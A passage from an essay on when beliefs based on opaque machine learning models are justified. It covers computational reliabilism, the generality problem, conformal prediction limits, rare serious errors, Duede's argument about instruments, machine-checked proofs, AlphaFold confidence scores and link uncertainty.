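Durán and Jongsma are also unclear about how much internal evidence can be left out. They write that computational reliabilism does not require transparency, but they also propose transparency as a further indicator and at one point call it necessary, though not sufficient. It is more defensible to say that internal evidence helps when it is available and that strong external evidence can sometimes make up for its absence. Deep networks provide little internal evidence, so they need better external tests.

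The remaining challenge is that opacity hides errors. A clinic may know that its classifier is wrong about 4% of the time without knowing which cases it gets wrong or what they have in common. Durán proposes tracing a serious error, once it has occurred, to an indicator that was inadequate for new conditions, incorrect for the purpose or missing. For example, a US system called NarxCare wrongly flagged a woman as a drug abuser because it had counted her pets' prescriptions as her own. Nobody assessing the system had checked whether it could distinguish the two.

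That method helps only once somebody has noticed the error. The woman knew that she had no drug problem, but a patient whose retinopathy the classifier has missed may not find out until their sight deteriorates. A clinic can estimate how many cases the classifier misses by having doctors regrade a random sample of photographs, including those it cleared. Predicting which cases it will miss is harder, and knowing something about how the classifier works helps with that.

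### Whether the theory assumes what it should supply

Grote and colleagues suspect that computational reliabilism is circular. Two of its original four sources, the history of implementations and expert knowledge, are informative only in a field that already has settled standards for using a model and judging its results. But introducing machine learning into a field often disrupts these standards. For example, there is no agreement on how much judges should rely on algorithmic estimates of risk. If nobody knows how to judge such a model, citing experts' acceptance of it assumes the kind of knowledge that the theory was meant to provide.

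Durán and Formanek recognise a related problem. They require the methods that establish reliability to be reliable too, because a faulty method can undermine everything built on it. For instance, a simulation meant to start from random conditions can't be trusted if its random number generator produces a pattern. Each method then needs support from another, and they admit they can't say where the chain ends.

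The chain can stop at a check that everyone involved accepts and that doesn't depend on the model. Retinal screening has such a check, because doctors were diagnosing retinopathy long before the classifier existed and can examine a patient's eye directly, so the objection has little force there. It is much stronger for a score meant to guide judges, because judges disagree about how to use the score and arrest records are a poor check on who has offended. Computational reliabilism therefore works best in fields that already have a good way to check whether an output was right.

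### When indicators conflict

A classifier may do well on one indicator and badly on another. Durán holds that indicators come in degrees, and that their importance depends on the setting and on people's values and goals. He acknowledges that he does not fully solve how to rank and weigh indicators, or how to handle conflicts between them. He considers two types of indicator necessary, technical performance and sound scientific practice, so a high score on the first can't make up for a complete lack of scientific grounding. But he doesn't specify how many indicators of one type a model must fail before it fails that type as a whole.

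One approach is to extend the calculation about classifiers for sale. Suppose the classifier that passed its test turns out to rely on a hospital's side markers, and that 5% of reliable classifiers and 50% of unreliable ones have a fault like this. If the fault and the test result are otherwise unrelated, the chance that the classifier is reliable falls from 90% to about 47%. But they may well be related, since a classifier can pass a test because of a shortcut. In that case, passing the test is weaker evidence of reliability, and the chance is lower still.

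Nobody has reliable numbers for such a calculation, so it is usually better to investigate the conflict than to weigh it. Researchers can cover the side markers and test the classifier again. If it performs about as well as before, the markers mattered less than they seemed to, and if its performance drops sharply, the original score was misleading.

Disagreement with experts is harder to judge, because Durán counts agreement with accepted knowledge in a model's favour. This can penalise a model for being right when the experts are wrong, as some of the physicists who supplied problems for *TheoPhysEval* were at first. Such a disagreement is a good reason to recheck both answers, but it is strong evidence against the model only if the experts' answer holds up under rechecking.

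### Being reliable and being able to show it

Durán's definition requires both that the system is reliable and that its makers and users followed the indicators, but a system can meet one condition without the other. The first version of Epic's sepsis model had a specialist developer, favourable test results and hundreds of hospitals using it, yet it did poorly at the University of Michigan. Conversely, a newly retrained classifier may be reliable before anyone has tested it.

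Durán and Formanek argue that a scientist can be justified in believing a result simply because it came from a reliable simulation, but that a scientist who thinks a particular method of checking is reliable has to give reasons for thinking so. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, call this position a hybrid of external justification, which depends on whether the process is reliable, and internal justification, which depends on the reasons a person can give. They argue that anyone deciding whether to use a system needs the internal kind, because people can only judge reliability from the evidence they have.

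They also argue that the belief-forming process includes the user. Their example is a rescue robot that maps radiation. The map shows only radiation from solid objects, so a police officer who doesn't know this could wrongly conclude from a clear map that a contaminated laboratory is safe. An officer who knows the limit would draw a more cautious conclusion from the same map. Only the second officer forms beliefs reliably, even though the robot's output is equally accurate for both.

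A regulator that approves a system tells other people they may depend on it, so it needs to be able to show that the system is reliable. It can't show this just because a classifier happens to be good. Schmidt and Blatt would have certifiers assess reliability, and think the required share of true beliefs should rise with the moral stakes. They would also give certifiers a "construction model", which describes the system's main parts, how they interact, the problems its developers foresee and what they have done about them. They follow Alvarado, who holds that an assessor needs some idea "of the sources and the nature of possible errors". Schmidt and Blatt conclude that computational reliabilism can't avoid every demand for transparency.

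A doctor can be justified in believing a system's output without repeating the regulator's work, if she has good reason to believe that competent people have done it and knows the system's limits, such as which patients and cameras the tests covered and how often a positive report is wrong. Durán and Jongsma stress that even a justified belief does not settle what to do. Two doctors may both believe a reliable system's report that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, and both put the baby's safety first, yet act differently. One may give antibiotics at once to prevent an infection, while the other may wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects.

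For a patient, the system's actual reliability matters most, because they could lose their sight if the classifier misses the disease, even if it has been certified. Few patients could assess the evidence themselves, so they depend on a doctor or regulator who can. But they do need to understand their choice of treatment. Durán and Jongsma argue that doctors should be able to explain the possible treatments, with their risks and side effects, and discuss which of them fits the patient's values. A doctor can do this without being able to explain the algorithm.

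## Reliability in single cases and rare serious errors

A regulator assesses a system as a whole, but a patient wants to know whether one particular output is right. Suppose a classifier is 97.4% accurate for most people but only 50% accurate for a group that makes up one person in twenty. Out of 10,000 people, it is right for 9,253 of the 9,500 in the majority and 250 of the 500 in the smaller group, so its overall accuracy is about 95%. About half of the errors affect the smaller group, but someone who knows only the overall figure would give both groups the same assurance.

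### Which class of cases counts

Each person also belongs to many other classes. A woman in the smaller group may be over 60, live in a city and have been photographed with a new camera, and the classifier may have a different error rate for each of these classes. Process reliabilism makes justification depend on how reliable a process is, so a reliabilist has to decide which rate counts. Philosophers call this the generality problem.

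In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) describe Smith, who looks out of a window and recognises a maple tree. The particular process in her eyes and brain happens only once, so any error rate must be that of a type of process it belongs to. It belongs to many types at once, including using eyesight, identifying a tree by its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid object (the window pane), which people usually do badly.

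Conee and Feldman think a solution must pick the relevant type by a general rule, give plausible verdicts, and not rely on a different theory of justification. For example, a rule that sorted beliefs by whether they were based on good or bad evidence would make reliability redundant. They called the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

### Buijsman's argument for a smaller range

Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, approaches the problem through machine learning. He imagines a user who can't see a picture and simply believes what an image classifier outputs. His argument has four steps:

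1. Over all possible inputs, almost every such classifier is unreliable.
2. People can still form justified beliefs from some of its outputs.
3. According to reliabilism, those beliefs must come from a process that is reliable over the relevant inputs.
4. So the relevant inputs must be a smaller set than all possible ones.

Plenty of evidence supports step 1. Many possible combinations of pixels are meaningless static, and most classifiers have no category for nonsense, so they mislabel it. They can also fail on recognisable objects. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested a well-known classifier, Inception-v3, on computer-generated pictures of 30 objects found in traffic. It named 83% of them correctly from common angles. When each object's rotation and position were random, the median share of correct answers fell to about 3%. Buijsman mentions an overturned school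 bus that the classifier labelled a snowplough.

Buses are rarely upside down in traffic, so the 97% figure doesn't measure how often classifiers make errors there. Newer classifiers may do better on these poses, but step 1 requires only that they fail on most possible inputs.

Step 2 is easier to dispute. Buijsman supports it by pointing out that models often outperform people in limited domains. Someone who thinks the outputs of opaque models are never justified would reject this step, and the rest of the argument would not change their mind.

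A reliabilist could also keep all possible inputs and describe the process more narrowly, for instance as "believing the classifier about ordinary views of buses". Buijsman replies that most theories distinguish processes by what happens in the believer's mind, which for this user is the same whatever the picture shows. One theory does count every factor that affects the error rate, but its classes are so narrow that each contains only right answers or only wrong ones, which would make every true belief justified and every false one unjustified.

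Buijsman therefore restricts the range to cases that are similar to the actual one in both content and input. When the output is "hammer", for example, the model's record for hammers counts. He also requires that the model's reliability over this range is not accidental. He applies this to software that classified people's gender from photographs. It was about 99% accurate for white men but only 65.3% for the group on which it performed worst. A user could be justified in believing its output about a white man's face but not about a face from that group, even though the software and the user's behaviour are the same in both cases.

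The restriction on content also helps with the Indian retinal system, whose all-clears (reports of no severe disease) were right far more often than its alarms. However, Buijsman also includes cases where the output should have had the content in question but didn't. The published rates imply about 9,283 correct all-clears, 11 missed cases and 347 false alarms per 10,000 patients. The false alarms should have been all-clears, so including them would lower the reliability of an all-clear from 99.9% to 96.3%. But a patient who has received an all-clear knows she is not one of the false alarms, so it makes more sense to judge her output by counting only outputs of the same kind.

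### Who decides which cases are similar

Buijsman suggests measuring the distance between inputs. He cites a formula that takes the difference between two cases on each variable, divides it by how much that variable typically varies, and adds up the results. Without that division, a ten-dollar difference in income would count as much as a ten-year difference in age.

Someone still has to choose the variables and decide how far the range extends. Suppose the smaller group in the opening example consists of people with a rare eye condition. If the distance measure leaves out the condition, most people counted as similar to a patient with the condition will not have it, and the output will seem reliable. If the measure gives the condition enough weight, the relevant accuracy is 50%. Whoever chooses the measure therefore decides whether the output is justified.

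Buijsman requires the range to consist of plausible cases, so it can include a face in different lighting but not a face with a third eye. He also rules out choosing the range to fit the cases the model happens to get right, or making it too small. For example, adding the numbers gives the right answer for 2 × 2, but that doesn't make addition a reliable way to multiply two and two. Beyond these limits, he describes the size of the range as a matter of balance.

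A purely mathematical measure isn't enough to judge whether two cases are similar. Vandenburgh points out that moving a patient a few centimetres can change most of the pixels in an X-ray, although it hardly changes the situation. Conversely, if a hacker replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with a copy of a sick patient's, the two images would be identical but the situations would be very different.

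Doctors can choose a better measure because they know which differences between patients matter medically. But a model's errors may depend on differences that a doctor would ignore, such as the side markers that affected the COVID-19 network's predictions. The hospital can divide the range into smaller groups and compare their error rates, but with an opaque model it has to guess which divisions to try.

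### When an output could easily have been wrong

Vandenburgh holds that people know only what they could not easily have been wrong about. Philosophers call this condition safety. A belief is safe if it is true in all nearby possible situations in which the person still holds it.

He imagines a classifier that recognises COVID-19 but mistakes SARS, a related disease, for it. A correct COVID-19 diagnosis can count as knowledge in a hospital with almost no SARS patients, but not in one with many, where the patient could easily have had SARS and received the same output. Safety requires a model to avoid only errors that could easily happen, so images altered to fool it matter only where people are likely to submit them.

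Vandenburgh concludes that people should trust a model only if they are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. This is too strict a condition for acting on screening results, since a doctor should follow up alarms even if many are false. It is more plausible when nobody will investigate further, as when a clinic sends a patient home.

This condition is also hard to test. A hospital can count its wrong COVID-19 diagnoses, but there is no agreed way to measure how easily a correct one could have been wrong. Grote and colleagues ask whether conditions like this are compatible with good statistical practice.

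### What statistics can guarantee for one person

Statisticians have studied a precise version of the gap between averages and individuals. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that put a range around a model's prediction and guarantee how often these ranges will contain the true value. A doctor might use such a range to tell a patient that a drug will lower their blood pressure by 10 to 15 points.

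In a simple version, a hospital takes 99 past patients whom the developers didn't use for training and measures how far the model's prediction for each was from the true result. Suppose the 95th smallest of these errors is 6 points. The hospital then gives every new patient the model's prediction plus or minus 6 points. If a new patient comes from the same population, her error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors. The chance that it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the other 99 is therefore at least 95%. This works for any model, however opaque, and any population.

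But the 95% is an average over patients. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) note in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that the ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they do better for everyone else. If under-25s were 4% of patients, ranges that were always wrong for them but right for 99% of the others would still be right 95% of the time overall.

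A patient would prefer a guarantee for people exactly like her. Barber and colleagues restate a result, proved by Vovk in 2012 and by Lei and Wasserman in 2014, that a method can guarantee 95% coverage for every individual input without assumptions about the population only if its ranges are infinitely wide on average. The only exceptions are inputs with a positive probability of recurring exactly. For other inputs, the data contain nobody exactly like the new patient, and without assumptions nobody can rule out an abrupt change in outcomes at her combination of age, symptoms and history.

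Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee, 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A hospital can achieve this by using ranges wide enough to fail for only 0.5% of all patients. Even if all the failures were in one such group, the ranges would still be right for at least 95% of its members. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better than this crude solution.

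A hospital can get more useful ranges if it requires coverage only for a limited collection of groups, such as patients of similar age and medical history, but it still has to decide which patients count as similar. How wide the ranges have to be depends on the collection's complexity, which Barber and colleagues measure by its VC dimension.

These limits apply equally to a simple formula that anyone can read, so opacity does not cause them. Knowledge of the subject can help get around them. If doctors have good reason to think a drug's effect changes only gradually with age, they can use results from 24- and 26-year-olds to predict the effect on a 25-year-old.

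### Close variants of the same question

Measuring reliability over similar inputs is most informative when a model performs evenly across them. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested whether 18 models do so, using 544 questions that are easy for people. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout but keep the logic. The researchers ran every question six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each question in a family four times.

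| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Some drop is inevitable, because a model has more chances to fail in 16 tries than in one. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread independently over all its tries, it would get all 16 right only about 70% of the time. It did better because most of its errors were on a few questions that it got wrong every time.

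Failures on those questions were hard to predict from results on similar ones. Among the 12 best models, failing one question only weakly predicted failing its variants. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant produced 78 failures in 108 tries, while the other three together produced 11, even though reviewers had checked that the logic was the same across the family. A user who had seen the models succeed on the other three questions would have had good reason to believe their answer to the fourth, but that answer would probably have been wrong.

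Kelly and colleagues selected questions that earlier models had failed, so these error rates don't apply to everyday questions. Individual human raters also made mistakes, getting 90.8% of the original questions right without tools.

It is also hard to decide what range of inputs to test a general-purpose model on. A retinal classifier takes one kind of photograph, so a clinic can list the cameras and patients it expects. People ask language models about contracts, computer code and family photographs, and no test set is a random sample of everything they might ask. The designers' intentions don't determine the range either. Buijsman points out that GPT-3, an early large language model, handled many more kinds of task than its designers had expected. He thinks it would be odd to call its accurate answers unjustified just because nobody had planned for those tasks.

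A company that uses a language model for a single job, such as reading the totals on invoices, can avoid much of this problem by testing the model on a random sample of its own invoices. Someone who asks a chatbot an unusual question may have no record of similar cases to consult.

### Rare errors with serious consequences

Even a model with a good record on similar cases may occasionally make a serious mistake. Durán discusses a 2020 talk in which Humphreys called such mistakes "statistically insignificant but serious errors". Humphreys thought that even one could be enough reason to stop calling a system reliable. Durán gives the example of a face recognition program with an excellent record that identifies the wrong person as a suspect.

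He also discusses the European rocket Ariane 5, which failed about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its navigation software tried to convert a value for horizontal speed from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit one, but the value was above the 16-bit limit of 32,767. The rocket swerved off course, began to break apart and destroyed itself. Engineers had reused the code from Ariane 4, where it had worked, without properly checking that it suited the new rocket's flight path.

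Durán treats this as a statistically insignificant error because the software had always worked before. But it had worked only on Ariane 4 flights and in tests that had not exposed the fault. On Ariane 5's flight path, the same conversion would have failed on every launch. The failure is therefore better described as distribution shift than as a rare error in the conditions of use.

In reply to Humphreys, Durán distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. If a serious error does not recur when people run the program again under similar conditions, he puts it down to bad luck, which leaves the system's reliability intact. If it does recur, people should look for a fault in the reliability indicators that gave them confidence in the system, and what they should do depends on the fault:

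- **An inadequate indicator** holds only in some conditions. A face recognition program's record with uncovered faces is inadequate once people wear masks, so users should suspend judgement until the masks come off or developers adapt the program.
- **An incorrect indicator** was never good evidence for the purpose, like the accuracy figure for Wu and Zhang's "criminal" faces. Users should replace it with a better one, even if this means giving up their belief in the outputs.
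- **A missing indicator** is a check that nobody thought of, as with NarxCare and the pets' prescriptions. Durán would let scientific and public scrutiny override the other indicators in such cases.

Rerunning the program is of limited use in machine learning. A typical classifier gives the same photograph the same grade every time, so nearly all of its errors are systematic. A language model's answers can vary because it usually chooses its words partly at random, but that randomness is part of how the system works. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, about half of the models' shortfall in consistency came from questions they got right on some tries and wrong on others. If a model recommended a lethal dose once in every hundred tries, a correct answer on the next try would not make it safe to use. Some failures also can't be repeated. Durán accepts that the Ariane 5 failure is one of these and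 suggests treating it as a case of an incorrect indicator.

He is more persuasive when he argues that some serious errors are inevitable, and that a theory of justification can't demand certainty. Humphreys's view still holds for some reliability claims. One false identification barely affects the claim that a program is right 99.9% of the time, but it refutes the claim that the program never identifies an innocent person as a suspect.

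### What a record without failures shows

Until a serious error comes to light, a hospital has only a record without one, and a simple calculation shows how much this record rules out. Suppose a system makes a serious error in a share p of cases, independently of one another. The chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

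The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 cases without a serious error, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate of such errors is below about 1 in 1,000.

At that rate, a programme that screened 600,000 patients, like the one in Tamil Nadu, would make 600 serious errors. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million cases without a failure and would have to check each one well enough to notice a failure.

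Test results are even weaker evidence about small groups. If 1% of patients have an unusual condition, a test on 3,000 patients will include about 30 of them. If the model gets all 30 right, that shows only that its error rate for people with the condition is probably below 10%.

For very rare errors, people therefore need evidence other than a clean test record. Durán notes that formal verification, a mathematical check of a program against its specification, would have detected the fault in Ariane 5's software. An engineer could have compared the rocket's expected speed with the limit of 32,767 without launching the rocket. A retinal network has no written rule to check, so a clinic that can't accept a serious error in one case in 1,000 needs either a much larger test or a separate safeguard that catches the network's mistakes.

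## Instruments, experts and independent checks

Scientists often rely on processes they can't inspect. They take readings from instruments they couldn't build and use theorems they couldn't prove, and few people object. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that the reasons that justify this reliance don't apply to deep networks. If they did, opacity would raise no new problem. Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep networks, but thinks they need a new kind of justification.

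### Duede's argument by elimination

The argument has four steps:

1. Scientists who rely on a process need a reason to believe it is reliable.
2. The familiar reasons are a good track record, a physical process that connects an instrument to the world, a procedure based on known principles, and an expert's good reasons.
3. A track record is not enough for a deep network, and a deep network has none of the others.
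4. So if scientists are justified in relying on one, it must be on some other basis.

Duede begins with the track record of deep learning as a whole. That record is unknown, because nobody has counted all the networks that researchers trained without success, and it would be weak evidence about any particular network anyway. A network's own record on held-out data is better evidence. But D'Amour and colleagues found that networks with equal test scores can behave differently in use. Many natural quantities also have fat-tailed distributions, in which extreme cases are far more common than in a bell curve, so even a test set with many unusual cases leaves out many others. Opacity then prevents scientists from working out where a network will fail.

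Trust in instruments such as the Geiger counter rests on a physical process as well as a track record. Radiation passing through the counter's gas, which has an electric field across it, knocks an electron loose. That electron frees more electrons, producing a detectable charge. If the voltage is high enough, this is physically necessary. Users don't have to understand the process. Seventeenth-century astronomers didn't know how their lenses magnified, yet Galileo kept improving his telescopes, and alchemists tested acids with litmus long before anyone knew about pH. In Duede's view, they needed only good reason to believe that a continuous physical process connected the instrument to what they were observing. A neural network also runs on a physical device, but its reliability depends on the function it has learned, which would give the same outputs on any working computer.

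Simulations rest on known principles. The equations for a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) have no exact solution, so a program approximates the motion in small steps. Nobody can check every step, but scientists know why the equations describe a pendulum, why the approximation works and when it fails. Engineers can also describe each step a deep network computes, but they don't know what principles, if any, the learned function implements, so they can't work out when those principles hold.

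A physicist who can't follow a proof may still believe the theorem, because the mathematician who proved it is well regarded and other mathematicians have reviewed the proof. These are grounds for thinking that good reasons exist. Duede quotes the philosopher John Hardwig, who held that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. For a network's output, the chain has no such end, because nobody can examine the network's reasons, even if it has reasons, as mathematicians can examine a proof. Saliency maps only let researchers infer what a network responds to from changes in its output.

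Duede's new basis is experimental study of the networks themselves. Researchers can vary the inputs, observe the outputs and form hypotheses about what a network responds to, much as they would study a natural system. DeGrave and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind when they swapped the side markers on chest X-rays. Duede considers such methods promising but not yet robust.

### How much the argument shows

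Duede's objections to track records also apply to transparent models. For example, the textbook epidemic model's fit to early case counts is a poor guide to the peak, because conditions change as the epidemic grows. But its equations show which quantity to measure next. Opacity makes it harder to foresee when changing conditions will make a track record misleading.

Fat tails matter less for accuracy than Duede suggests. Accuracy depends only on whether each prediction is right or wrong, so Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of cases, as long as the test cases are random draws. Fat tails do cause trouble when the size of an error matters. Suppose a model predicts flood damage, and one flood in 10,000 does more damage than the other 9,999 combined. A test on 1,000 random floods has about a 90% chance of including no such flood, and it could then greatly underestimate the average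 error in dollars, whether the model is opaque or a simple formula.

Duede's account of instruments is also open to dispute. A retinal photograph records light from the patient's eye, and the classifier's grade depends on the photograph. So a causal chain runs from the eye to the grade, just as one runs from the Moon to the image in a telescope. Duede acknowledges that many instruments combine physical processes with calculation, but he would require the calculation to follow known principles.

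It isn't clear why the calculation should need known principles when early telescopes did not. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, point out that philosophers of experiment have long accepted that people can come to trust an instrument without understanding how it works. An early astronomer could point a telescope at a distant tower, then walk over to check what it had shown. To trust its view of the Moon, the astronomer also had to assume that the lens bends moonlight the same way as light from a tower. That was reasonable for a piece of glass, but it is much less reasonable to assume that a network will respond the same way to a new camera, because its output can depend on almost anything in an image. Users don't have to understand the causal link between input and output, but they need some reason to expect it to stay stable, and with deep networks they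 often lack one.

Duede's demand also looks stricter than the one we make of drugs, since doctors prescribe some on the evidence of trials even though nobody knows how the drugs work. His own categories suggest an explanation. He counts randomised trials as scientific instruments, and statisticians know the principles behind a trial even when the drug's mechanism is unknown. A test on randomly sampled cases is an instrument in the same sense. It measures the network, using the principles behind Hoeffding's inequality. A hospital can base its belief on the test, within the test's limits, without deciding whether the network is more like a telescope or an expert.

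### Outputs that people can check one by one

A test measures how often a network is right, but sometimes people can also check an individual output. Duede relies on this in his paper on scientific discovery. Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with ideas, from the context of justification, in which they establish whether those ideas are right. Duede argues that opacity is a problem mainly when scientists treat a network's outputs as findings. If they treat the outputs as hints, they can justify the final result by other means.

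One of his cases is about aftershocks. The best theory of where they occur was only a little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.583. Researchers divided the ground into small tiles and trained a network to predict which ones would have an aftershock within a year of a large earthquake. It achieved an AUC of 0.85, which showed that the theory was missing something. The researchers then searched for known physical quantities that matched the network's predictions, and found three that accounted for nearly all the variation in them. All three relate to how an earthquake changes the stress in the surrounding rock, and geophysicists had not considered them relevant. Geophysicists could now judge a theory based on these quantities as they would any other, by whether it fits established physics and predicts aftershocks well.

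The second of those tests needs new earthquakes. The researchers picked the three quantities because they matched a network trained on past earthquakes, so a theory that uses them would probably fit those earthquakes even if the pattern didn't hold elsewhere.

Mathematicians don't have this difficulty, because a valid proof settles the matter whatever its origin. The clearest example is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves three variables. Trying every choice takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis was that the time needed by any method grows exponentially with n, and is at least 2ᶜⁿ for some fixed c greater than zero. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes this as a claim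 about the worst case.

An OpenAI model refuted this by finding a faster algorithm. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports on his blog that the algorithm's running time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n). This is slower than exponential growth because √log n grows without bound, so the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n.

OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel rejects the proof unless every step follows from earlier steps by fixed rules of logic. The result does not depend on who or what wrote the proof, so mathematicians don't need to know how the model found its algorithm or how often it is right about other problems.

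The model's track record doesn't matter either. A few months earlier, OpenAI had published ten other machine-checked results. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog that the company hadn't said how many problems its model had failed to solve at similar expense. Anyone estimating the model's success rate would need that number, but a mathematician could believe any of the ten theorems without it because a machine had checked the proof.

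People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, as the newsletter Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* The kernel would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. This check matters more when the model does the translation itself, as it did for the ten earlier results, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider examined the Lean statement behind the refutation and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, but with a weaker limit on the running time than the main theorem gives. The weaker limit is still subexponential, so it is enough to refute the hypothesis. Readers have to verify the stronger limit from the manuscript because the machine check doesn't cover it.

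Szeider also calculated how large a formula must be before the algorithm starts to save time. The version that achieves the main theorem's limit tries every choice of values for any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the conditions in the list), and no computer could store a formula that large. People therefore have excellent grounds for believing the refutation but no practical use for the algorithm.

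Few model outputs come with a proof. To check a classifier's grade of a retinal photograph, a doctor has to examine the photograph or the eye, which is the work the clinic wanted the classifier to take over.

### Checking a selection, and reading a confidence score

Researchers can save labour by checking only what a model flags. Doboszewski and Elder describe a search for asteroid trails in the Hubble Space Telescope archive. More than 11,000 volunteers had found 1,488 trails, and researchers used their classifications to train a network. The network then searched the full archive and found 2,487 new candidates. The researchers inspected these and confirmed 1,701, or 68%.

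Doboszewski and Elder conclude that the network's opacity doesn't undermine judgements about its reliability, because experts corroborated its outputs and people already knew what asteroid trails look like. The figures support a slightly different conclusion, that the network was useful because scientists inspected its candidates. About a third of the candidates failed inspection, so the unchecked list would have made a poor catalogue. Inspecting the candidates also can't show how many trails the network missed. To estimate that, someone would have to examine a random sample of the images it passed over.

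AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, has made far more predictions than laboratories can check. Proteins are chains of amino acids that typically fold into particular shapes, and determining one shape by experiment can take months or years. Duede cites protein folding as a case in which scientists treat a model's outputs as findings, and the model's opacity therefore makes those outputs harder to evaluate.

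AlphaFold gives each amino acid in a predicted structure a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how well that part will agree with experiment. Biologists can test the scores without looking inside the network. They group predictions by score and compare each group with structures that laboratories have determined. High-scoring parts usually match well, but some parts with very high scores are wrong. Many low-scoring parts belong to stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. A high score can also mislead someone asking a different question. Some proteins switch between several shapes, and a high-scoring prediction of one shape does not rule out the others. Similarly, a high score for a mutated protein does not mean that the mutation leaves its shape intact.

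Even a well-calibrated score can mislead people who look only at the most surprising predictions. Suppose that 2% of high-scoring structures are wrong, and that a biologist follows up only those that contradict what she expected. If half of the wrong structures and 5% of the right ones contradict her expectations, then out of 10,000 structures she follows up 100 wrong ones and 490 right ones. About 17% of her selection is wrong, although the score was accurate for the whole collection. A surprising prediction is still worth testing, but its high score is a much weaker reason to skip the experiment.

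A confidence score is also an output of the model, so it needs its own validation. Good calibration on familiar cases may not carry over to new ones, as D'Amour and colleagues found with images from a new type of retinal camera. For a protein unlike any that laboratories have studied, biologists have to assume that the score is as reliable as it was for the others.

### Evidence that connects a model to its subject

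That assumption is more plausible when there is independent evidence for the pattern a model uses. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that link uncertainty, the lack of such evidence, limits what scientists can learn from a model more than opacity does. She begins with a completely transparent model, in which the economist Thomas Schelling represented a neighbourhood as a board with two types of coin. If fewer than 30% of a coin's neighbours are of its own type, it moves to the nearest empty square. After enough moves, the board becomes segregated.

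Anyone can follow the rules of Schelling's segregation model by hand, but they didn't explain why real cities are segregated. When Schelling introduced the model, there was no evidence that people's preferences about their neighbours cause segregation in real cities. Researchers found limited evidence for this years later, which made the model more informative even though nobody had learned anything new about how it worked.

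Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. One classifies moles as healthy or cancerous, and extensive medical evidence supports the link it depends on. She limits this conclusion to the patients the evidence covers, because the developers trained the network mainly on white skin and it is unreliable on other skin tones.

Another network, called Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. Its developers trained it on about 700,000 patients and tested its predictions of 78 conditions on 76,214 patients. It did better than competing models overall and was good at predicting schizophrenia, which doctors find difficult. But it had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. The developers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test reveals little about a patient. Sullivan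 takes this as a sign that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests rather than the development of disease. She thinks the patterns it found are worth investigating in clinical trials or long-term studies, which could strengthen the evidence linking them to the development of disease.

The third network, by Wang and Kosinski, classifies people's sexual orientation from their faces. Given five photographs each of a gay man and a heterosexual man, it identified the gay man 91% of the time. For women, the figure was 83%. The photographs came from dating websites, where people choose how to present themselves, and all showed white Americans. The network was meant to support the theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. Sullivan points to the network's reliance on grooming and to existing research that counts against this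 theory.

Sullivan's argument is about understanding a phenomenon, but link uncertainty also affects whether to believe a model's outputs in new settings. Doctors have medical reasons to expect cancerous moles to keep looking different from healthy ones, but nobody has a comparable reason to expect grooming habits and dating photographs to stay the same from one country or decade to the next.

However, evidence for a link between appearance and disease doesn't show that a particular network uses it. COVID-19 does cause visible changes in the lungs, but the networks that DeGrave and colleagues tested still relied heavily on other parts of the X-ray. A hospital considering a mole classifier therefore needs evidence both that a mole's appearance reveals cancer and that the classifier responds to the relevant features. Sullivan thinks saliency maps can help show which features a classifier responds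 to. Editing the images, as DeGrave and colleagues did, tests this more directly.

### When nobody can look at the answer

Astronomers who make images of black holes cannot check them directly, the way a dermatologist can check a diagnosis by cutting out a mole and examining it under a microscope. The Event Horizon Telescope (EHT) combines signals from radio telescopes around the world to capture as much detail as an Earth-sized telescope would. But each pair of telescopes records only a small part of the information in a full image, and many very different images would fit the data. Imaging algorithms fill the gaps using assumptions, for instance that brightness varies smoothly.

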